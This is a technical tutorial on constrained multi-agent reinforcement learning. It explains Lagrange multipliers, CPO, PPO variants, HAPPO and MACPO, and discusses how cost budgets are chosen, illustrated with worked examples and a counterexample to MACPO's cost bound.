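# Training cooperating agents under cost limits: MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and related methods

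## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents to earn a common reward while keeping unwanted events, such as collisions, below a preset limit. The agents may be vehicles, warehouse robots, or separate controllers for the joints of a single robot. Two methods from 2021, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, are common reference points in the field. Most of their parts come from earlier work on single agents and on teams without cost limits.

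Agents that are each safe alone can still create a hazard together. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two cars at a junction with no traffic lights. Each has learned to cross safely when the road is empty, but neither car's training took account of the other, so when they arrive at the same time, both drive on and collide. An engineer who tested either car alone would find no fault, so the cars must be trained and tested together.

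### From one agent to a constrained team

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step $t$, it observes the state $s$ of its environment and takes an action $a$. The environment then gives the agent a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

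The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in that state and then following $\pi$. The advantage is $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$. An action with a positive advantage does better than the policy's average in that state, and training makes such actions more likely. These quantities are not known exactly, so a neural network called the critic estimates them from experience. After training, the agent acts from its policy without the critic.

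A Markov game extends this to $n$ agents in one environment, where the next state depends on the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ of all of them. A constrained Markov game adds costs. In the version that Gu and colleagues use, all agents receive the same reward $R$, and the team return under the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is

$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

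Separately from the reward, the environment emits costs, which record the unwanted events: say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Agent $i$ may have several own costs, numbered by $j$, and each has a budget $c^i_j$ that its expected total must respect:

$$J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\Big] \le c^i_j.$$

A joint policy is feasible if it meets all of these conditions, and the task is to find the feasible joint policy with the highest $J$. Because the limit applies to an expectation, a single run can exceed it. Without discounting, a budget of 0.1 collisions permits one collision in every ten runs on average.

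The cost $C^i_j$ depends only on the state and on agent $i$'s own action, but the other agents' actions still affect it through later states. In the junction example, if both cars enter at the same step, the next state contains a crash, and both incur a cost then. Gu and colleagues justify this definition of the cost with the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the resulting traffic can soon put them in that danger.

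Other formulations give the team a shared cost that depends directly on every agent's actions. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) puts two agents on a four-by-four grid, applies a penalty of 1 whenever both enter the same square, and limits the expected total. If the total is too high, it doesn't show which agent should have taken another route.

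### Why a budget and not a fixed penalty

A simpler idea is to leave out the budget and, for each unwanted event, subtract a fine from the reward. OpenAI explained why this works badly when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks with costs. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a budget, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

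The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on cost. For a single cost with expected total $J_C$ and budget $c$, training maximises the Lagrangian

$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi}) - c\big),$$

which is reward minus the multiplier times the excess cost. After the policy has adapted to the current price, the multiplier moves by the excess, scaled by a step size $\eta$:

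$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi}) - c)\big).$$

An invented example shows the mechanism. A team of warehouse robots drives at pace $x$, earns an expected return of $20x - x^2$, and has $x$ bumps on average. The budget is 4 bumps. With no price on bumps the best pace is 10, for a return of 100 and 10 bumps. At price $\lambda$ the best pace is $(20-\lambda)/2$. Start at $\lambda = 0$ with a step size of 1:

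| Multiplier | Best pace, and expected bumps | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 10.5 | 4.75 | 0.75 |

The multiplier settles at 12, where the robots bump 4 times and earn a reward of 64. If the number of bumps had dropped below the limit at any point, the multiplier would have fallen.

A designer who sets the fine before training has to guess it. A fine of 6 leaves 7 bumps, and a fine of 20 makes the robots stand still. The correct fine also depends on the reward: if the reward for deliveries doubles, a fine of 12 leads to 7 bumps again and the correct fine becomes 24, while the budget of 4 stays the same. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, states that there is no way to convert a desired level of safety into the correct fine before training. It adds that a fixed trade-off, even one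 that ends in safe behaviour, doesn't account for safety during training. A multiplier only partly solves this second problem, since the robots above were over budget at every step while the fine rose to 12.

In practice, training changes the Lagrange multiplier before the policy has reached its optimum for the current value. Diddigi and colleagues interleave the policy and multiplier updates but change the multiplier more slowly, so that the excess cost they measure roughly reflects the policy's response to the current multiplier.

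The update rule above has a theoretical weakness when applied to teams. The constrained problem is equivalent to choosing a policy first and then the worst $\lambda$ for it. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, $\lambda$ can grow without limit, so the policy scores minus infinity. If the policy stays within the limit, the worst $\lambda$ is zero, so it keeps its full reward. The update rule reverses this order by choosing $\lambda$ first and then the best policy for that $\lambda$. Both orders give the same value only under strong duality. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues point out that single-agent problems satisfy this condition but constrained Markov potential games, which include teams with a shared reward, do not, so methods that rely on it are potentially unsafe there.

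Lagrange multipliers can work well on teams, but they aren't guaranteed to converge to the best joint policy that meets the cost limit. Suppose one joint plan has a cost of 10, another has a cost of 0, and the limit is 4. A single agent can meet the limit on average by randomly choosing the first plan 40% of the time. Two agents that choose their actions independently can't coordinate their random choices, so they would sometimes play mismatched halves of the two plans. If mismatched halves get no reward, the multiplier may push the team back and forth between a plan that exceeds the limit and one that leaves it unused.

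### Keeping each update small

Any of these methods has to predict how a changed policy would perform, using runs that the old policy produced. The usual prediction is the surrogate

$$L_\pi(\bar\pi) = J(\pi) + \sum_{s} \rho_\pi(s) \sum_{a} \bar\pi(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a),$$

which takes actions from the new policy $\bar\pi$ but states from the distribution $\rho_\pi$ that the old one visits. A new policy leads to different states, so the prediction can get worse as the policies move apart. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) gives a limit on the damage:

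$$J(\bar\pi) \ge L_\pi(\bar\pi) - C\,D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\bar\pi), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the bound uses its largest value over all states. An update that improves the right-hand side cannot lower the true return. The formula is of little practical use as written, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant $C$ is about 39,600 times the largest advantage, and the penalty for almost any change to the policy exceeds the apparent gain. The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence below a small number $\delta$. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region.

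Costs fit into the same scheme. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a cost advantage $A_C$ in the same way as the reward advantage and require each update to satisfy

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le c$$

as well as the KL limit. In words, the present cost plus the predicted change must fit the budget. Their algorithm, CPO, works out afresh at every update how much reward to give up, so it has no slowly adapting multiplier. It also comes with a worst-case guarantee: after an update from this rule, the true cost exceeds the budget by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to roughly 1,400 times $\epsilon$. The guarantee is real but loose, and nobody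 should read it as a promise that the cost stays under the line. On the Safety Gym tasks Ray and colleagues found that CPO performed poorly beside methods with a learned multiplier, which surprised them.

TRPO and CPO both need second-order information about the KL divergence, which is expensive for large networks. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, gets a similar effect from ordinary gradients. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the ratio $r_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$, which is 1 before the update, and maximise

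$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a clipping width, typically 0.2, and is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in CPO's guarantee. Taking the minimum caps how much a change in an action's probability can raise the objective, but not how much it can lower it. If an action has advantage $+1$ and the new policy makes it 1.5 times as likely, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. It stays at 1.2 if the ratio rises further, so the gradient no longer pushes the policy to make the action more likely. With advantage $-1$ and the same ratio, the terms are $-1.5$ and $-1.2$. The minimum is the unclipped $-1.5$, so the gradient still pushes the policy to make the action less likely.

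Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy far from the previous one but does not prevent it, so PPO has no hard trust region. It still did well when Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best variant with a KL penalty averaged 0.74, and updates with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged $-0.39$.

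### Training together, acting alone

A deployed agent usually observes only its own surroundings, but training often takes place in a simulator where the full state is available. Centralised training with decentralised execution takes advantage of this. During training, a critic may use the global state or the other agents' observations. The critic is not needed after training, so each agent can still act on local information.

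Three versions of PPO for teams are useful baselines because they maximise reward and ignore cost. They show how much reward a team can get, and how much cost it incurs, without a cost limit.

IPPO, or independent PPO, gives each agent a critic with local inputs and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Its weakness is that the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) nevertheless found that IPPO matched or beat more elaborate methods on several combat scenarios from the game StarCraft II. Clipping was essential, and a lower learning rate did not replace it. They suspect that clipping suppresses updates that would disrupt the other agents' learning.

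MAPPO, multi-agent PPO, keeps the clipped objective and gives the critic global information. How much this helps is unclear. On "corridor", a hard StarCraft map, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported a win rate of 80% for IPPO and 0% for an early version of MAPPO. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reports 98.4% for IPPO and 100% for MAPPO on the same map, using its own settings for both. Implementation evidently mattered more there than the critic's inputs. The central critic did make a difference in five-player Hanabi, a card game about hidden information, where MAPPO's average score was 23.04 and IPPO's was 20.75.

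Yu and colleagues also let identical agents share one set of policy parameters, which speeds up learning, but sharing can hurt performance when agents need to play different roles. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) constructs a game in which the team scores 1 only if a particular half of the agents choose 0 and the other half choose 1, or the reverse. Agents with separate policies can score every time, but with one shared policy the best expected score is $2/2^n$ for $n$ agents, or 1/512 for ten.

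Separate parameters do not remove the deeper problem. As in the junction example, changes that would each help alone can hurt when made together. In a second example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents draw numbers $a^1$ and $a^2$ from bell curves with means $-0.25$ and $0.25$, and the reward is the product $a^1 a^2$. The expected reward is $-0.0625$. Agent 1 would do better with a higher mean, because agent 2's is positive, and agent 2 would do better with a lower one, because agent 1's is negative. The trust region lets each mean move by at most 1. A full step by either agent alone would raise the expected reward, but if both take full steps at once, the means become $0.75$ and $-0.75$ and the expected reward falls to about $-0.56$.

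HAPPO, heterogeneous-agent PPO, avoids this with a sequential update. Agent 1 moves to $0.75$. Agent 2 then takes that new mean into account, moves up to $1.25$ instead of down, and the expected reward rises to about $0.94$. Behind this lies an identity that holds for any shared reward. For two agents it reads

$$A(s, a^1, a^2) = A^1(s, a^1) + A^2(s, a^1, a^2),$$

so the joint advantage is what agent 1 contributes by itself plus what agent 2 contributes given agent 1's action. If each agent in turn makes its own term positive, the sum is positive, whatever the order. Kuba and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this procedure never lowers the team return. HAPPO approximates it with clipping, and in their tests on StarCraft and simulated robots it outperformed both IPPO and MAPPO.

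### Where the methods came from

Single-agent research developed through CPO in 2017 and PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a learned multiplier and which Ray and colleagues tested in 2019. Research on cooperating agents began at about the same time. By May 2019, Diddigi and colleagues had trained cooperating agents with multipliers, and one of their three algorithms used central critics and separate policies. *Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control* (2020), on voltage control in power grids, defined a constrained Markov game with a cost limit for every agent.

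*CMIX* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2021) is designed to enforce both peak limits, which apply at every step, and limits on long-run totals. It subtracts a large constant whenever a step breaks a peak limit, and treats the reward as another constraint by requiring it to reach a minimum level. The agents then maximise the smallest margin across all constraints while the algorithm adjusts the required reward. CMIX builds on QMIX, a method that combines the agents' separate value estimates so that each agent's best choice is also the team's. Adding constraints makes this match imperfect, because the constraint with the smallest margin for an agent may not be the one with the smallest margin for the team. Liu and colleagues add a loss term to reduce this mismatch. Gu and colleagues object that CMIX offers no rigorous guarantee of safety during training.

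*Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Safe Dec-PG, which needs no central trainer and handles constraints that depend on all agents' actions. In October 2021, Gu and colleagues combined HAPPO's sequential update with the two single-agent approaches. MACPO takes its hard limits from CPO, and MAPPO-Lagrangian takes its multipliers from PPO-Lagrangian. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) still uses MACPO as a baseline.

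## Choosing the cost and its budget

Before training starts, the designer must decide which agent incurs the cost of an unwanted event, how the costs in one run combine into a single number, and whether the limit applies to the average over runs or to every run. These decisions determine what meeting the limit guarantees. For example, a team can meet a limit on its average cost and still crash in half of its runs.

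### Own cost or shared cost

In MACPO's theory, an agent's own cost depends only on the state and that agent's action. Such a cost suits events that one agent clearly causes, such as a robot bumping into a shelf. With a separate budget for each agent, one robot's low cost can't offset another's high cost. Own costs are also easier to predict. Gu and colleagues estimate the change in agent $i$'s cost from agent $i$'s new policy alone, then add an allowance that grows as the other agents' policies change.

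That allowance can be too small. Suppose agent 2 operates a gate, and agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 if the gate has hit it by the next step. Agent 1 can't affect whether this happens, so all its actions have the same expected cost and its cost advantage is zero everywhere. The allowance is proportional to agent 1's largest cost advantage, so it is also zero. If agent 2 learns to close the gate more often, agent 1's cost rises, but the supposed upper bound on it does not change. Anyone who trains with a separate cost for each agent should measure every agent's cost again after the whole team has updated.

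Some events can't be attributed to a single agent. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) simulate three robots that push one package around obstacles. Whether the package hits an obstacle depends on all three pushes together, so a function of one robot's push can't describe it. The robots share a cost that measures how far the package intrudes into a 0.02 m safety margin around an obstacle.

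A designer can express such an event as an own cost by waiting one step, until the crash is part of the state, and then assigning every robot a cost for it. In its StarCraft tests, *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* similarly assigns every agent a cost for all the units the team loses. These own costs are identical, so they measure the event correctly but, like any shared cost, don't show which robot was at fault. Zheng and colleagues therefore allocate the shared cost among the robots by their influence on it.

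The same paper defines team cost as the mean of the agents' costs, which can hide an uneven distribution. For example, three robots with 2 bumps each have a team cost of 2, and so do three robots with 0, 0 and 6 bumps. If no robot may take more than a certain amount of damage, each one needs its own budget.

### Splitting a shared budget

When the shared cost is the sum of the agents' own costs, a designer can replace the shared budget $c$ with parts $c^1, \dots, c^n$ that add up to it. If every agent stays within its part, then

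$$\sum_{i=1}^n J^i(\boldsymbol\pi) \le \sum_{i=1}^n c^i = c,$$

and the team meets the shared limit. The split is sufficient but not necessary. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "conservative approximation" for a replacement constraint of this kind, which guarantees the original one but may exclude policies that the original allows.

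In an invented example, three warehouse robots share a budget of 6 bumps. Robot A works in a narrow aisle, and B and C work on an open floor. Robot A loses 10 points of return for each bump it has to avoid.

| Robot | Bumps at best pace | Return at best pace | Equal part of budget | Bumps under equal split | Return under equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
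| C | 1 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Team | 6 | 80 | 6 | 4 | 60 |

At their best pace, the robots use exactly the shared budget of 6 bumps. An equal split allows each robot 2 bumps, which forces A to slow down. The team then loses a quarter of its return and leaves 2 of the 6 permitted bumps unused. Splitting the budget into 4, 1 and 1 would avoid this loss, but the designer would have to know those numbers before training.

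The equal split causes a worse problem if A can't go below 3 bumps at any pace. The team could still meet the shared limit with 3, 1 and 1, but no joint policy meets the equal split. If each robot has its own multiplier, A's keeps rising because its cost never falls to 2, and reward eventually has almost no effect on A's training. The multipliers of B and C stay at zero. Seeing this pattern in a training log is a reason to move some of the budget to A or return to a single shared budget.

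*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single budget because agents give up different amounts of reward for the same reduction in cost. In its opening example, two delivery robots approach a narrow corridor, and one is carrying an urgent package. Either can give way to avoid a collision, but delaying the one with the package loses more reward. In another task, three buildings share one cap on grid electricity, so a reduction by any of them helps all three stay under it. With a shared budget, the agents can learn during training who should give way, instead of having this fixed in advance by a split.

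How to split the budget also depends on what the robots' own costs add up to. If each robot's own cost is the full team cost, each robot needs the full budget of 6, because dividing it by 3 would hold the whole team to 2 bumps. If a collision between two robots counts once for each of them, the own costs sum to twice the number of collisions, so a limit of 6 collisions corresponds to individual budgets that sum to 12.

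### Discounted cost and episode cost

The formal budget in a constrained Markov game usually applies to discounted cost, whereas a training log often shows the plain total for an episode. These are different units. If a team incurs cost at a steady rate $k$ for $H$ steps, the two totals are

$$\text{episode cost} = kH, \qquad \text{discounted cost} = k\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

Gu and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000-step episodes in their MuJoCo tests. With those settings, the episode cost is $1{,}000k$ and the discounted cost is almost exactly $100k$, a factor of ten. The factor changes when the costs are not steady:

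| Costs in a 1,000-step episode | Episode cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 at every step | 50 | 5.0 |
| One crash at the start | 1 | 1 |
| One crash after 100 steps | 1 | 0.37 |
| One crash after 500 steps | 1 | 0.007 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, about 150 crashes at step 500 add as much to the discounted cost as one crash at the start, so a policy can reduce that cost just by crashing later.

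Confusing discounted cost with total cost per episode can lead an engineer to misjudge whether a run met its limit. The pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts the budget from the average output of the cost critic, which estimates discounted cost. A steady cost that meets a budget of 5 may therefore total about 50 per episode. An engineer who compares that 50 with the budget will wrongly conclude that the multiplier failed. An engineer who wants at most 50 per episode and enters 50 as the budget has allowed about 500.

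You can't always tell from a paper's formula which unit its experiments use. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) give costs their own discount factor. They then train with budgets of 1 and 6 on 100-step episodes, divide each budget by the number of steps, and compare the results with about 0.01 and 0.06 cost per step. That conversion is right for undiscounted cost, but at a discount of 0.99, a budget of 1 would permit a steady cost of about 0.016 per step.

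*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* deliberately trains its policies on discounted cost but bases its budget and multiplier on the undiscounted cost measured in real episodes. The policy and multiplier updates therefore don't follow the gradient of one common objective, as noted in the paper. However, if the multiplier settles, the average undiscounted cost per episode is within the stated budget. With any method, the safest check is to save the cost at every step of some test episodes and calculate both the discounted and undiscounted totals from that data.

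### What a limit on the average permits

Because the limit is on an average, single runs can exceed it, and a multiplier that brings the long-run average under the limit doesn't bound how many of them do. A small budget can give a stronger assurance. Let the cost be 1 at every unsafe step and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

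If the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most 0.1, then at most 10% of runs contain an unsafe step. This too is a conservative approximation, because a policy that is unsafe in only 1% of runs, but for 50 steps each time, has an expected cost of 0.5 and exceeds the limit of 0.1.

Discounting breaks the inequality, because violations late in an episode add little to the total cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for a fixed episode length the resulting error shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$. It also gives a tighter limit that removes the error, which amounts to multiplying the budget by $\gamma^T$, the weight of the last step. For a 1,000-step episode at $\gamma = 0.99$, that reduces a budget of 0.1 to about 0.000004, which is hardly usable. It is therefore better to leave this cost undiscounted when the aim is to limit the probability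 of a violation.

### The worst moment of an episode

A sum treats one deep intrusion into a safety margin like many shallow ones. Where depth matters most, the designer can limit the worst violation in each episode. A maximum isn't a sum of separate step costs, so the usual methods can't handle it directly. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, solve this for a single agent by keeping a running maximum $M_t$ of the violation $v_t$ and charging only its increases:

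$$M_t = \max(M_{t-1}, v_t), \qquad D_t = M_t - M_{t-1}.$$

With $M$ starting at zero and $v_t \ge 0$, only a violation worse than any earlier one adds cost:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation $v_t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Running maximum $M_t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Added cost $D_t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

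The additions sum to 0.5, the worst violation of the episode. With discounting, the total would also depend on when the peak occurred, so Zheng and colleagues leave the cost undiscounted when they apply the method to teams.

The running maximum must also be an input to the cost critic. A violation of 0.5 adds 0.3 to the cost if the worst so far was 0.2, and nothing if the worst was already 0.5, so the physical state alone doesn't determine the cost. Zhao and colleagues add the maximum to the state. Zheng and colleagues give the maximum only to the critics, so the robots don't need it after training.

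Repeating a violation adds no cost, so the package in the table could stay at a depth of 0.5 for the rest of the episode without further penalty. A designer who cares about both depth and duration needs two costs. The limit also still applies to an average. If half the episodes have a peak of 0 and half a peak of 1, the expected peak is 0.5. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps the running maximum but aims to satisfy the limit with high probability.

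Zheng and colleagues compared peak cost with step cost, giving every agent the same cost, and neither form did better in every task. When robots pushed a package past one obstacle, 74% of episodes were free of violations with peak cost and 58% with step cost, though almost none reached the goal safely with either. When agents had to stay within communication range as they travelled, they kept the connection in 3% of episodes with peak cost and 90% with step cost, but they reached the goal in 54% of episodes with peak cost and only 13% with step cost. Step costs add up to at least the peak, so part of the difference may come from stronger pressure on the policy.

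Like CMIX, *DePAint* (2023) subtracts a large number from a safety score whenever a step breaks a peak limit. The score's average must stay above a limit of its own, and the subtraction is meant to push it below. This works if the violation is certain and early. If the number is 100 and the violation occurs in 1% of runs, the average falls by at most 1, which may leave it above its limit.

### Limits at every step

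The strictest choice is to forbid violations at every step of every run. Li and Azizan (2024) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* that collision avoidance requires this, and that the limits on expected cost in MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian don't ensure it. But Zhao and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee it during training without prior knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. Without that knowledge, the agents have to commit some violations to learn which actions cause them.

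A limit that applies at every step can't always be met. A fast car one metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but no braking or steering can prevent the crash. Li and Azizan use the term "controlled invariant set" for a set of states in which the agents can remain safe indefinitely. The agents maximise reward inside the set that their method identifies, and outside it they only try to keep violations small. A designer who wants such a limit must start episodes inside a controlled invariant set, because training can't otherwise satisfy the limit.

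## Updating agents in turn under hard limits: MACPO

MACPO, short for multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, updates the agents one at a time. Each agent takes into account the changes earlier agents have just made and looks for a policy that raises the team's reward while keeping its own predicted costs within their budgets. The reward prediction uses an exact identity, but the cost prediction relies on a bound that fails in some very simple games, which weakens MACPO's safety guarantee.

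### Why taking turns can raise the team's reward

The two-agent identity behind HAPPO extends to any number of agents. Number them in the order in which they update. Let $Q^{1:h}(s, a^{1:h})$ be the expected return when agents 1 to $h$ take the given actions in state $s$ and the others follow their current policies. If no agent's action is given, this is just $V(s)$. Agent $h$'s advantage is the difference that its action makes once the earlier agents' actions are known:

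$$A^h(s, a^{1:h-1}, a^h) = Q^{1:h}(s, a^{1:h}) - Q^{1:h-1}(s, a^{1:h-1}).$$

When these differences are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{n} A^h = (Q^{1} - V) + (Q^{1:2} - Q^{1}) + \dots + (Q^{1:n} - Q^{1:n-1}) = Q^{1:n} - V = A(s, \mathbf{a}).$$

Suppose the expected return is 10, and it becomes 12, then 11, then 15 as three agents' actions become known in turn. Their advantages are $+2$, $-1$ and $+4$, which sum to the joint advantage of 5. Taking the agents in another order would change the individual advantages but not their sum. Gu and colleagues point out that the identity needs no assumption about how the joint value divides among agents, whereas QMIX needs one.

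Kuba and colleagues built HATRPO, the trust-region counterpart of HAPPO, on this identity. Agent $h$'s surrogate is its expected advantage when the agents before it already use their new policies:

$$L^h(\bar\pi^{1:h-1}, \hat\pi^h) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\ a^{1:h-1}\sim\bar\pi^{1:h-1},\ a^h\sim\hat\pi^h}\big[A^h(s, a^{1:h-1}, a^h)\big].$$

In the idealised scheme, each agent in turn chooses the policy $\hat\pi^h$ that maximises $L^h - \nu D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h, \hat\pi^h)$. The constant $\nu = 4\gamma\max|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$ comes from TRPO's bound, computed here for joint actions.

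The team's return can't fall under this scheme. TRPO's bound, applied to the joint policy, subtracts $\nu$ times the joint policy's largest KL divergence. Because the agents choose their actions independently in each state, that divergence is at most the sum of the agents' own largest divergences. Combined with the advantage identity, this gives

$$J(\bar{\boldsymbol\pi}) \ge J(\boldsymbol\pi) + \sum_{h=1}^{n}\Big[L^h(\bar\pi^{1:h-1}, \bar\pi^h) - \nu D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h)\Big].$$

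An agent that keeps its old policy contributes zero to this sum, whatever the earlier agents have done, because its advantage averages to zero under that policy. An agent that maximises its bracket therefore never contributes less than zero. The practical version of HATRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence, as TRPO does.

### Adding the budgets

To add costs, Gu and colleagues give each agent a surrogate for each of its own costs:

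$$L^i_j(\bar\pi^i) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\ a^i\sim\bar\pi^i}\big[A^i_j(s, a^i)\big].$$

The cost advantage $A^i_j(s,a^i)$ averages over what the other agents would do under their old policies. Their new policies affect only the allowance, which is the last term of the upper bound in the paper's Lemma 4.3:

$$J^i_j(\bar{\boldsymbol\pi}) \le J^i_j(\boldsymbol\pi) + L^i_j(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i_j = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,a^i}|A^i_j(s,a^i)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

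The theoretical procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, starts each round by computing every advantage exactly and drawing a random order of agents. Each agent in turn then maximises its reward surrogate minus the KL penalty, while keeping its own cost bounds, including the allowance for agents that have already updated, within its budgets. It must also stay within a radius that protects the other agents' budgets. To find this radius, the procedure takes the gap between the current bound and the budget for each cost of each other agent, divides it by that cost's $\nu^i_j$, and uses the smallest result.

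The radius is usually tiny. If another agent has a cost of 4.9 against a budget of 5, with a largest cost advantage of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, then $\nu^i_j$ is 39,600 and the radius is about 0.0000025. If that agent's cost is exactly at its budget, no other agent can change its policy until that agent lowers its own predicted cost. Since the best policy often uses the whole budget, the procedure can stall near the best policy.

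Theorem 4.4 guarantees that, if the initial joint policy is feasible, every later joint policy meets every cost limit and earns at least as much reward as the one before. This guarantee is stronger than CPO's, which allows the cost to exceed its limit by a bounded amount.

### A game in which the cost bound fails

The gate example in the previous section suggested that the allowance for other agents can be too small. A numerical version shows that Lemma 4.3 is false as stated. In this invented game, agent 2 sends the team into a hazardous state at the first step with probability $p$. In that state, agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does, and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends without cost. The discount factor is 0.9, so agent 1's expected cost is $0.9p$.

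| | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's true expected cost | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Agent 1's cost advantage, any state and action | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the cost after moving from $p = 0.1$ | 0.09 | 0.09 |

As in the gate example, agent 1's cost advantage is zero everywhere, so the surrogate and $\nu^1$ are zero too. The cost doubles, but its supposed upper bound stays at 0.09.

The error in the proof is that Gu and colleagues apply TRPO's bound with agent $i$'s own cost advantage. For joint policies, the bound holds for the advantage of the joint action. The substitution is valid if only agent $i$ changes its policy, or if the other agents' actions don't affect agent $i$'s later costs. Neither condition generally holds when a whole team updates sequentially.

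Theorem 4.4 fails along with the lemma. Suppose the team gets a reward of 1 in the hazardous state, agent 1 has a budget of 0.1, and agent 2 has no cost of its own. The radius that should protect agent 1 is its unused budget divided by zero, which imposes no limit. The KL penalty on reward still keeps agent 2's steps small, so $p$ grows by only about 0.3% per round. After about 40 rounds, $p$ passes 0.111 and agent 1 is over budget. From then on, Algorithm 1 can't find an acceptable policy for agent 1, because no change to agent 1's policy lowers its predicted cost.

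*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, a later paper by Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), partly repairs the bound by extending the lemma to a shared cost and building its constant from the advantages of joint actions. In the game above, the largest such advantage is 0.81, because entering the hazardous state leads to a discounted cost of 0.9, against an average of 0.09. The constant becomes 291.6, and for the move from 0.1 to 0.2 the bound allows the cost to rise by 10.7, far more than the actual rise of 0.09.

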